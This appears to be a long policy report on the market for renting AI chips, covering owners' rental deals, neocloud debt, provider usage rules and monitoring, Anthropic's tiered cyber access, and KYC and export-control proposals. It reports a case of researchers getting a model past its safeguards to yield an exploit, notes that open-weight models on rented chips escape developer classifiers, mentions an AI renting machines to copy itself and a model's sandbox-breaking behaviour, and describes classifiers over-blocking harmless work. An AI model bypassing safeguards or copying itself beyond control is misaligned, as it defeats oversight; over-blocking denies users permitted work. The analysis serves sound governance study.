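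Google keeps some of its chips and supplies others on a huge scale to Anthropic, a direct competitor. According to the investment firm InterCapital, Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, agreed in April to supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of them from 2027.

Google doesn't always keep ownership of its chips. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. SpaceX can ask for its chips back after a notice period, but Google can't do that with chips it has sold. Google is evidently willing to give up control of chips permanently in exchange for a competitor's money.

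Google can rent chips to Anthropic, a rival, because its own successful models, search business and large cloud let it earn a return on its chips without defeating Anthropic. It has also invested in Anthropic, so it recovers part of any business it loses to the company. Selling more chips of its own design also spreads the cost of developing them. A company can still be short of one kind of chip while it sells another. Google rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX, presumably in part for cloud customers whose software runs on Nvidia's hardware.

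Amazon's interests are even closer to its tenant's. According to InterCapital, Amazon agreed in April to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years and secured up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. If Anthropic does well, Amazon collects the rent and its stake in Anthropic gains value.

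Meta long kept its chips for itself and used many of them for its social networks rather than for frontier AI. A ranking of AI models therefore does not reliably predict which owners will rent out chips. An owner whose chatbot has few paying customers may still have an excellent use for its chips if they improve recommendations and so sell more advertising.

Even Meta was in talks to lease computing power to Anthropic, for up to $10 billion over two years, according to a July Reuters report cited by Fortune (2026). That is at most about $417 million a month, far less than SpaceX receives. Meta was also renting chips from CoreWeave and Google at the time, so the talks don't necessarily mean that it had too many. An owner may rent out chips because they are in the wrong place, of the wrong kind or free for only a couple of years.

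### Why neoclouds must rent out their chips

A neocloud's main business is renting out chips, so it seldom has to choose between its own work and a tenant's. It may use a few machines to test software or sell access to open-weight models, but it typically has no frontier model to train or social network to run. In the keep-or-rent model, keeping a chip is worth close to nothing to a neocloud, so almost any rent above the cost of running the chip is worth accepting.

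Debt makes renting more urgent. Suppose a neocloud spends $50 million on 1,000 chips and the equipment around them, and borrows $40 million of that at 10% interest. If it repays the loan in four equal yearly instalments, each is about $12.6 million, or $1.44 per chip per hour, whether or not the chip is rented. To cover that, the company has to rent its chips out 48% of the time at $3 an hour, or 72% at $2 an hour, before paying for electricity or staff. A hyperscaler can leave machines idle for a few months in the hope of a better price, but this company would soon miss a payment.

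In the autumn of 2026, neoclouds were having trouble getting long loans. *Neoclouds Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that Nebius borrowed $3.5 billion from Citi for only 364 days, at an interest margin that rises every 90 days. Borrowers usually plan to replace such a loan with a longer one, but investors in riskier corporate debt were holding off until after the US midterm elections. Another neocloud, Crusoe, had borrowed against its gas generators. Firmus, which rents out chips in Australia and Singapore, abandoned its share sale in October, with up to $550 million in chip payments due by December.

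In October, before rents began to fall, The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* described investors' worries about how much debt the young cloud companies were taking on. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that manufacturers will ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026. More supply would help renters, but it would also reduce the value of the older chips that secure many loans.

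A cautious lender can finance a smaller share of the purchase. In the example above, the lender covered 80% of the cost and the neocloud found the other $10 million. If the lender covered only 60%, the neocloud would need $20 million for the same chips. It could raise the money from shareholders or, more easily in a shortage, require deposits from its customers, though few small customers can afford them.

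Lenders also care about who will pay the rent. Fluidstack leases buildings for its chips and sells GPU-hours to AI developers. Its landlords can borrow for the buildings because Google has promised to cover the leases if Fluidstack fails to pay. TensorWave, which rents out only AMD's chips, relies on AMD's credit for a $6.5 billion lease in Texas. A neocloud without such a backer needs customers that banks trust to pay. A five-year rental contract with Meta is good security for a loan, but one with a new start-up may be worth very little.

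Debt explains the pressure to rent out chips, but a neocloud without debt would still rent them out. Lightning AI says it bought its chips outright, and it sells GPU-hours like the others. Without a lender to satisfy, such a company can more easily wait for a good price or accept customers who want a machine for a day. Not every neocloud makes money on what it sells. Second Order by TKN reports that the neocloud ChronoScale billed customers $41.5 million in the quarter to August for services that cost it $45.6 million to provide.

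### The richest rivals get the most

These cases fit the view that owners rent out chips when tenants can earn more from them, but an owner with strong products can still rent out many of its chips. SpaceX, which had a weak product, rented out over half its chips. Google has strong products and still gives about half its AI compute to its cloud business, though some of that compute runs Google's own models for customers. Strong products let an owner keep many chips for its own use without losing money on them, and give it less reason to accept a low offer.

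SpaceX is also just one company, with an unusual chief executive, and it made its first large deal a month before selling shares. Musk could change his mind about Grok, as he did about Anthropic. The safest inference is that rivalry alone did not stop a sale worth tens of billions of dollars, even during a shortage, when refusing would have hurt Anthropic most. Grok had few customers for Anthropic to take, so SpaceX gave up little by helping Anthropic. OpenAI might decide differently if Anthropic asked to rent its chips.

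Ehsan notes that renting out chips also hurts the owner in the longer term. The rent from Anthropic and Google lets SpaceX keep building, but the chips help both companies improve models that already outperform Grok. Each improvement makes it harder for SpaceX to earn more from its own models than from rent, which it would need to do before taking the chips back. An owner that starts renting out chips to cover a bad year could therefore keep doing so for much longer than it planned.

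The tenants in the largest deals are big companies. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $325 million every three days or so, which is as much as Runpod, the specialist in short rentals, takes in as revenue in a year. The market moves chips very effectively from an owner with a weak product to a developer with a strong one because Anthropic can commit billions of dollars a month. A university that could make excellent use of 1,000 chips cannot compete with that.

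Some of this compute still reaches small customers as tokens. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Anthropic immediately used the capacity from Colossus 1 to raise customers' usage limits for Claude Code and its Opus models. A programmer who kept hitting those limits in April could do more work in May. But a research group that wanted to run its own model on the same chips would have had to wait for Anthropic to give some back.

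## What do cloud providers forbid, and what can they see?

Customers who can afford chips or tokens must still follow the provider's rules. Companies that rent out chips ban fairly few uses and normally don't look at what customers run. Companies that sell model access ban much more, and their software can check each request as it arrives. For some work in cybersecurity and biology, developers sell their best models only to approved customers.

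### Rules for chips and rules for models

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a one-page acceptable use policy that dates from July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and doesn't mention AI. Customers may not break the law, violate other people's rights, incite violence, exploit children, attack computer systems or send spam. Google's cloud policy, last changed in October 2025, begins with similar general bans.

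AWS has an additional policy for AI services "that we provide", including other companies' models. Customers may not, for example, get around a model's safety filters or let AI perform "a lethal function in a weapon" without human authorisation. Someone who rents a bare machine from AWS and installs an open-weight model on it seems to fall outside this policy, although AWS's general bans still apply.

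CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy*, also from 2021, is more detailed than the AWS policy but mostly about networks. Customers may not conceal their identity, and they need written consent to mine cryptocurrency or to "conduct any security or malware research on or using CoreWeave Services". Read literally, the research rule covers a researcher who uses an open-weight model on CoreWeave's chips to look for flaws in her own software.

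Anthropic's much longer *Usage Policy* bans weapons design, malware, election disinformation, many kinds of surveillance, and some legal uses, such as writing erotic stories. When a customer uses Claude to give medical or legal advice or to screen job applicants, a qualified person must review the recommendation. These rules also apply to customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud.

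Anthropic forbids customers to train AI models on Claude's output without permission, which directly affects the advantage that inference gives. Anthropic itself can use Claude's expensive reasoning to train cheaper models, as in the cycle Ord describes, but a customer who buys the same tokens has to ask first. If the customer instead runs an open-weight model on rented chips, the model's licence determines whether they can train on its output, and many licences allow it.

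### Suspension and appeal

AWS can suspend an account as soon as it gives notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use is a security risk, could be fraudulent or could make AWS liable. If the customer can't fix the problem, or doesn't within 30 days, AWS can close the account. It can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. CoreWeave can suspend a customer if it decides, in its "good faith discretion", that they have broken the rules, even by accident. Criminals sometimes use stolen accounts, but both companies generally hold the account's owner responsible for what happens on it.

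Customers who prepay CoreWeave can lose money if it cancels their account. Suppose a start-up prepays $165,000 for a year's use of an eight-GPU machine, at $2.35 per GPU-hour, and CoreWeave cancels halfway through because of a serious violation. The unused half is worth about $82,000. But under its *Terms of Service*, CoreWeave recalculates the charge for the used half at its on-demand rate. If that rate is $3.53 per GPU-hour, the used half costs about $41,000 more, and the start-up gets back only about $41,000.

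Neither company's standard terms describe an appeal process. A customer can argue with support staff or sue, but both companies limit their liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A research group that had spent $10,000 in that time could recover at most about that much, which might not cover its legal fees. Anthropic can warn customers, or slow, suspend or end their access. Its policy doesn't describe an appeal process either, though the company has a separate form for users who think it disabled their account by mistake.

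Developers used to explain even less about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that in 2023 all ten leading developers published their bans, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

Big customers can negotiate their own terms. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI defines the use policy as the copy attached to the contract. An ordinary customer has to accept the version on CoreWeave's website, which CoreWeave can change at any time.

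### What a chip provider can observe

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is an early and detailed account of what cloud providers know about their customers. It proposes that governments use these companies as intermediaries in regulating AI, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. A provider could protect AI systems from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, check customers' claims about their work, and cut off those who break the rules. The paper predates OpenAI's o1 and is mainly about customers who train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, so it is less useful for understanding small renters who only want inference.

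The table summarises their findings, which draw partly on interviews with six commercial providers.

| Information | Does the provider collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment card, internet address | Yes | Often |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip's processor and memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
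| Code, data and model | Not normally | Not applicable |

A provider can calculate the maximum number of operations a customer could have run from billing records alone. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the 3,226 GPU-hours that $10,000 bought in November could perform at most about 1.2 × 10²² operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, more than 8,000 times as many. The provider can therefore rule out that the customer trained a frontier model using them.

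It is harder to tell what the customer did do. Training on many machines tends to keep the chips steadily busy, and the machines regularly exchange data with each other but send little outside. A service that answers the public's questions is busier at some hours than others and sends its answers out over the internet. Inference scaling may be harder to recognise, because a customer who makes thousands of attempts at one mathematics problem also keeps the chips steadily busy and sends little out, although its machines exchange less data with each other than they would in training.

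Heim and colleagues cite a study in which software was trained to tell ten types of AI model apart using data on how the chips were running. It was right 95% of the time. They doubt that it would do as well in a real data centre, where customers' software and machines vary more, and they warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high. If 10 out of 10,000 customers were breaking a rule, and the software misjudged 5% of the rule-breakers and 5% of everyone else, it would flag nine or ten rule-breakers and about 500 innocent customers.

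Even perfect software of this kind would show the provider only that a customer was running a large model, not what questions the model was answering. Because a chip provider can't see individual requests, it can't refuse one and can only close the account. It may still hear about misuse from the victims. AWS invites outsiders to report attacks that come from its machines and asks them for network logs. But outsiders have such logs only when the harm reaches their computers, not when a customer uses rented chips to plan something and then carries it out elsewhere.

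Providers reserve different rights to look at customers' data. AWS promises not to access customers' content except as necessary to run its services or obey the law. CoreWeave reserves the right to "access, read, preserve, and disclose any information" when it reasonably believes this is necessary to enforce its terms. Customers with valuable secrets may therefore care which company they rent from, even if neither normally looks at their data.

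### Confidential computing

Confidential computing replaces part of that promise with a technical barrier. The chip works on data inside a protected area and encrypts whatever leaves it, so the company that runs the machine can't read the data. The chip can also produce a signed report of the software it loaded, which lets the customer check the machine for tampering. Nvidia has built this into its data centre chips since the H100.

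This lets a start-up run a secret model on a competitor's chips with much less risk that the competitor will copy it. It also makes one kind of oversight harder for regulators, because a provider that has the right to inspect a customer's data may no longer be able to. The provider still knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long.

Heim and colleagues also saw a possible benefit for oversight. With more development, a customer might be able to prove which model it ran, or what type of data it trained on, without revealing anything else. This was still a prospect in 2024, and it would work only if customers had to supply the proofs, since those with something to hide would not volunteer them.

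Anthropic plans a different compromise for model access. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company normally keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which some businesses can't accept. Under the new system, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, prompts and answers would stay in storage that the customer controls, but Anthropic's automated monitoring would still check them there.

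### One model with two levels of access

A company that sells model access can monitor its customers more closely, because its own systems process every prompt. Anthropic uses classifiers, small AI systems that look for potentially harmful requests while a customer is using the model. When one flags a request to Fable 5.2, a weaker model usually answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology).

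Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Both cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Customers have to apply for Mythos, so access to it depends on permission rather than a higher price.

For most scientists, the difference between Fable and Mythos is small. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos scored 75.3%. Security researchers lose much more. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that its generally available models "block most cyber work", because the skills used to find and fix a flaw also help someone exploit it.

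Verified customers can get around this at one of three levels. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
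| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations only, up to 25 users | None |

An independent researcher with a passport and a paid plan can get Mythos within days for defensive work. But she can't get access for writing exploits, because individuals don't qualify. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers, evidence of recent work and a business registration at least a year old, so a new one has to wait even if its testers are excellent. Firms need separate approval to use this access for clients.

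If Anthropic turns an applicant down, they can apply again after seven days. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest level of access.

The safeguards have also blocked a good deal of harmless work. After Anthropic tightened them in July, it admitted that the new classifier flagged more innocent requests during ordinary coding (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). In August the company cut biology blocks by about 85%, though it still barred work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If that cut was safe, most of the biology requests blocked earlier were presumably harmless. Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic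 considers its safeguards as strong as before (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

A government can also remove a model from sale. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case it supplied an exploit. The US government then placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which forced Anthropic to suspend both models worldwide. Poireault reports that the government lifted the controls after 19 days. Until then, customers who had built their work around Fable had no way to restore access, but someone running an open-weight model on rented chips could carry on.

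### Excluded countries and owners

Cloud providers also refuse customers based on their location or ownership. CoreWeave's standard terms, last changed in 2022, exclude customers in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Crimea, and anyone on US sanctions lists. These exclusions follow US sanctions law as it stood then.

Anthropic's rules go further. Its usage policy forbids customers from using Claude, or giving others access to it, outside supported regions. In September 2025 the company announced that it would also refuse businesses more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the business operates. A Singapore start-up that is 60% owned by a Chinese company is therefore excluded, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore.

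The rule applies to giant companies and start-ups alike, so wealth doesn't exempt a business from it. But it is one company's rule, so a business that can't buy Claude may still be able to buy another developer's model, or rent chips and run an open-weight one, unless the law forbids that too.

### Whom the limits hold back

The strongest safeguards apply to model access, so someone can avoid them by running an open-weight model on rented chips. The model then runs without the developer's classifiers, and the provider normally can't see the prompts. GLM 5.3's browser attacks show that open-weight models can already do serious damage. Criminals are unlikely to follow CoreWeave's rule about written consent, though honest researchers may feel bound by it.

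The limits can even favour attackers, because an attacker needs only one flaw, whereas a defender has to find and fix all the serious ones. If a safeguard hinders both equally in reasoning about software flaws, the defender probably loses more. This is a good reason to give defenders quick access, which a two-day decision for individuals partly provides.

It is a weaker argument for dropping the safeguards, because as long as the best closed models are ahead of the open-weight ones, an attacker who has to use an open-weight model gets less for the same money and needs more skill to run it. Longer reasoning can make up some of the difference, until its gains flatten. Heim and colleagues point out that providers' identity and billing records can also help investigators trace an attack afterwards. These obstacles may deter small-time criminals, but probably not a well-funded group.

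Owning chips doesn't exempt a company from Anthropic's rules. A company with 100,000 chips of its own can't run Mythos on them, because Anthropic keeps the weights. The company has to apply for access like any other customer. Anthropic rents most of its chips but can use Mythos without applying.

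## Must cloud customers prove who they are?

US law doesn't generally require someone who rents AI chips to prove their identity. Providers normally ask for an email address and a way to pay, and they must not serve people or countries under US sanctions. Two presidents have ordered stricter checks on foreign customers since 2021, but these have apparently never taken effect. Most proposals for AI-specific checks target customers who train very large models, so a small actor who rents chips for inference would fall far below their thresholds.

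### How banks do it

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking, where governments use them against money laundering and terrorist financing. A US bank must establish who its customers are. If a customer is a company, the bank must also identify the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, because criminals can hide behind companies that exist only on paper. The bank looks more closely at risky customers, keeps monitoring accounts, and reports suspicious activity to the US Treasury.

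*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how these banking rules at first achieved little. Regulators didn't enforce the reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some people split larger sums between days or accounts, a practice called structuring that is now a crime. By one estimate, complying with financial crime rules also cost US financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022.

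### From bank accounts to chips

In their paper, Egan and Heim set out the first detailed know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for AI compute, though Microsoft had already suggested the idea. They wanted to close a gap in US export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them. They opposed a complete ban on renting to China, partly because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall a chip once it has been exported.

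Egan and Heim's scheme sets a threshold for the total number of operations a customer's chips perform, which providers can work out from their billing records. They suggested starting at about the number used to train GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Providers would receive warnings when a customer reached, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached it without passing the checks would lose access.

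For customers above the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation and a list of directors. It would also record the name, birth date, nationality, home address and government identity number of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. It would check these details against government registers, ask roughly what the compute was for, and keep records. It would tell the government about high-risk customers, such as those with unclear funding or wanting far more compute than a leading model needs.

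Egan and Heim also mention that an AI system might try to rent machines to copy itself onto. Providers could stop it by checking that every customer is a real person or a registered company.

Egan and Heim mainly wanted governments to know who was training the most powerful models. Later proposals differed in purpose and scope. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes KYC among eleven mechanisms for halting all training above a worldwide ceiling, and mentions 10²⁵ operations as a possible starting point for that ceiling. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks with no compute threshold.

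### The US orders and the proposed rule

On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies. The order was a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers for attacks and then moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. In October 2023, President Biden extended the effort to AI by adding a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. He also wanted US providers to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities.

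The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, combined the two orders in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would require US providers to collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and internet addresses. Providers would have to verify the identities only of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, and would have to keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used.

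These checks would apply even to a free trial. Only the separate duty to report AI training depended on the size of the model, and the bureau postponed setting the exact conditions.

The training reports lost their legal basis in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order. The 2021 order rests on a 2015 national emergency over cyberattacks, which Trump extended in March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The department could therefore still try to finish the identity checks. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. That entry is based on a copy from March 2025, but no final version seems to have followed.

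### Conditions on chips sold to China

The US government has imposed know-your-customer (KYC) conditions on some chip exports. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, it reviews applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, whereas before it presumed it would refuse them. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is how many trillion operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on.

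An exporter who wants this treatment must get a description of how the buyer will check its own customers and send it to the bureau. The checks must keep out military and intelligence users, weapons programmes and companies on US restricted lists, including any that would use the chips remotely. The exporter must also list the intended remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent company is in one of them.

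If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify two further conditions. The buyer may not pass the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone the application didn't name, unless the bureau agrees. The buyer also may not give a barred user remote access to such a model.

This rule has no minimum amount of compute, and according to its explanatory text, the buyer must control cloud use for inference as well as training. Taken literally, the rule requires the list to include even a student in Shanghai who plans to rent one of these H200s for an afternoon. But a cloud company can't name next year's casual customers in this year's application, so the list probably works best for large tenants that have already signed contracts.

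Enforcement is also difficult. The bureau says it will routinely confirm parts of what exporters certify, but the chips will be in China, where the bureau depends heavily on what the buyer tells it. If a buyer breaks its promises, the bureau can refuse further licences but can't switch off the chips. Egan and Heim described this weakness of exports.

### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Export controls have traditionally covered chips that cross a border, not customers who use them over the internet. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security didn't consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22, would let the bureau require licences for remote access to controlled chips.

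Two senators had introduced a companion bill the month before (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). IAPS, an AI policy think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the legislation as still moving through Congress on 30 July, and it doesn't appear to have become law since.

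Even if the bill passes, it would only give the bureau a power, and small customers would notice no change until the bureau used it. In November the bureau used its existing powers to require licences for chips in data centres that supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

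The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold to impose duties on companies that develop models, not on those that rent out chips. When Egan and Heim surveyed other governments in 2023, the UK was considering how to measure compute but was wary of burdening companies, and Japan saw no need for further AI regulation yet.

India has gone much further than the United States. In April 2022, its cybersecurity agency ordered data centres and cloud companies to record each customer's validated name and address, ownership, and reason for hiring the service, and to keep these records for at least five years. The order isn't specific to AI, but it has no compute threshold, so it covers even a customer who rents a single chip.

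### What a small customer has to show

In 2021, the Commerce Department asked how US providers identify their customers. Respondents said that practice varied, but that providers normally required an email address and a payment method. The table shows what a small customer can typically expect.

| Seller | What the customer typically provides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Email address, name, payment card, often a telephone number | Company practice |
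| Neocloud, by the hour | Email address and payment method | Company practice |
| Neocloud, long contract | Company details and evidence that it can pay | Company practice, often to satisfy lenders |
| Marketplace | Email address and payment method, sometimes only prepaid credit | Company practice |

None of this normally involves a passport or a list of owners. US sanctions law applies to all these sellers, so they have good reason to ask where customers are and to check their names against the sanctions lists. But the law forbids serving certain customers and doesn't prescribe how to identify everyone else. Someone who gives a false name and pays with a stolen card may therefore be able to use a machine until the provider or the card's owner notices.

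Access to a model can involve stricter checks, though these too are company practice. A security researcher applying for Anthropic's Mythos has to prove more about herself than she would to rent eight H100s and run an open-weight model on them.

### Why inference escapes the thresholds

For a customer who rents H100s at $3.10 an hour, the most operations a budget can buy is

*F* = (*budget* / 3.10) × 3,600 × 10¹⁵.

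Here 10¹⁵ is an H100's approximate speed in operations per second. The table compares the result with the 10²⁵ that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention and the 10²⁶ in Biden's order.

| Budget | Maximum operations | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.12% | 0.012% |
| $1 million | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 12% | 1.2% |
| $3 million | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 3.5% |
| $86 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1,000% | 100% |

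A start-up that spent its whole $3 million on chips would stay below both thresholds, but much smaller sums can pay for dangerous work. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each. If all of that money went on renting H100s, someone could pay for about 86,000 attacks before reaching 10²⁶ operations.

A limit on total operations also makes less sense for inference than for training. The total for a training run gives some indication of how capable the model is, but the total for inference keeps growing for as long as the service runs. A company that answers customers' questions on 100 H100s around the clock would pass 10²⁵ operations after just over three years, without its model becoming any more dangerous. A threshold for inference would need a time limit, such as operations per month, and even then it would mostly measure how busy a company was.

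Egan and Heim expected few customers to be near their threshold, because a frontier training run uses so much more compute than almost anything else. Inference spending probably has no such gap. It ranges from a student's $20 to Anthropic's billions, with many ordinary businesses in between. If the government lowered the threshold to $10,000 of rental, it would cover many of those businesses and still miss a $1,000 attack.

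Inference is also easier than training to split between providers. The 2,995 independent attempts that cost $389 in the earlier example could be divided among ten providers, with about 300 attempts and a $39 bill at each. The customer would have to open ten accounts but would lose almost nothing else. Providers could detect splitting by comparing customer lists, and cryptographic methods let two companies do this while revealing only the customers they have in common. Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict such sharing. A customer with a small budget has little reason to split the work, because their spending is already below the threshold.

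The paper deliberately leaves out inference, though it suggests that governments might oversee it later. Its monitoring ideas treat inference as less worrying than training, since a provider would investigate a customer who had promised to run models but seemed to be training one.

The 2024 proposal has a similar gap. It defines training as any process by which a model learns from data, so a customer who ran an existing model a million times would trigger no report. It also covers only services that let customers run software they choose. Ordinary model access doesn't, so someone who spent $10,000 on tokens would probably be outside the rule.

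The proposed identity checks would suit inference better than the thresholds do, because they would apply to foreign customers no matter how little they spent.

### Objections

Customers and providers both worry about privacy. Egan and Heim answer that their scheme needs only identity records and the chip-hours that providers already count, not the customer's code or data. This is a good reply for a company that spends $50 million, because its bank already knows who owns it. It is weaker for an individual under a scheme without a threshold, because hackers could steal the identity records of thousands of people that a provider stores for two years. The bureau left national identity numbers out of its proposal because it thought checking them was unnecessary and too burdensome.

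Identity checks would cost more per account for providers with fewer new customers. The bureau estimated that a manager would take about 20 minutes to check each new account, at a cost of $39, which is about what a customer pays for 11 hours on an H100 at the advertised rate of $3.53 an hour. A provider would also have to update its procedures and certify them every year, which by the bureau's lower estimates costs about $6,600. The total comes to about $105 per account for a provider with 100 new accounts a year and about $40 for one with 10,000.

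Egan and Heim reply that a high threshold would affect few customers, mostly at large companies that can afford the checks. That doesn't apply to the 2024 proposal, which has no threshold for identity checks. The bureau estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, so it evidently had little idea how many small resellers there were. An individual who rents out a few spare machines through a marketplace might count as a provider too. The proposal would let resellers adopt a larger provider's procedures, which should save them some work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the department to assess the costs for small businesses.

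The Chamber also argued that good cybersecurity practices would deter abuse better than identity checks. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the goal but predicted that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Skilled hackers can use stolen identities, but the checks would still make each new account slower and more expensive to get, which matters when attackers rely on replacing servers quickly. The two approaches are also compatible, since the bureau offered to exempt providers that could show they followed good security practices.

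Infrastructure companies wanted to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models, according to i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Self-certification would be cheap and protect customers' privacy. It wouldn't stop customers from lying, though a false certificate might make those who lie easier to prosecute.

Customers may also move abroad. Egan and Heim reply that US companies dominate the cloud market, and that the United States could press other countries to adopt similar rules by threatening to withhold chips. They would prefer cooperation, as in banking, where an international body founded by the G7 in 1989 sets common standards. Their argument is fairly convincing for frontier training, because few places outside the reach of US companies have tens of thousands of suitable chips. But a small renter needs only one machine with eight chips,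 which is available in many countries.

India's order had such an effect within months. Several companies that sell virtual private networks, which hide a customer's internet address, removed their servers from the country in 2022 and continued to serve Indian customers from elsewhere. Those companies sell privacy, so they had more reason to leave than an ordinary cloud provider would. Under the US proposal, a customer might not even have to switch companies to avoid identification, because the proposal doesn't count a US provider's foreign subsidiary as a US provider.

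## Did renting abroad give Chinese companies the chips they could not buy?

Chinese AI companies are probably the largest real test of renting chips instead of owning them. They had plenty of money, but US export controls barred them from buying Nvidia's best chips, so they rented those chips in other countries, mostly in South-East Asia. By one estimate, chips rented abroad made up 23% of China's computing power in 2026. On 19 November, the US began requiring a licence for large rentals of this kind, and within weeks suppliers were reportedly halting deliveries to the region.

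### Renting, buying through subsidiaries and smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but these controls did not cover renting. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore use an H100 in Malaysia without the export licence that Nvidia would have needed to ship the same chip to Shanghai.

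A Chinese company might also try to buy chips through a foreign subsidiary, such as one in Singapore, and run them there. The subsidiary would own the chips, so this is not renting, and the controls on sales apply. The Commerce Department addressed this route in guidance of 31 May 2026. According to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the bureau's November rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself is. Exporters had some reason to be unsure before the guidance. Morrison Foerster notes that in May 2025 the bureau announced it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. That left unclear whether the parts of the rule that restated older guidance were still valid.

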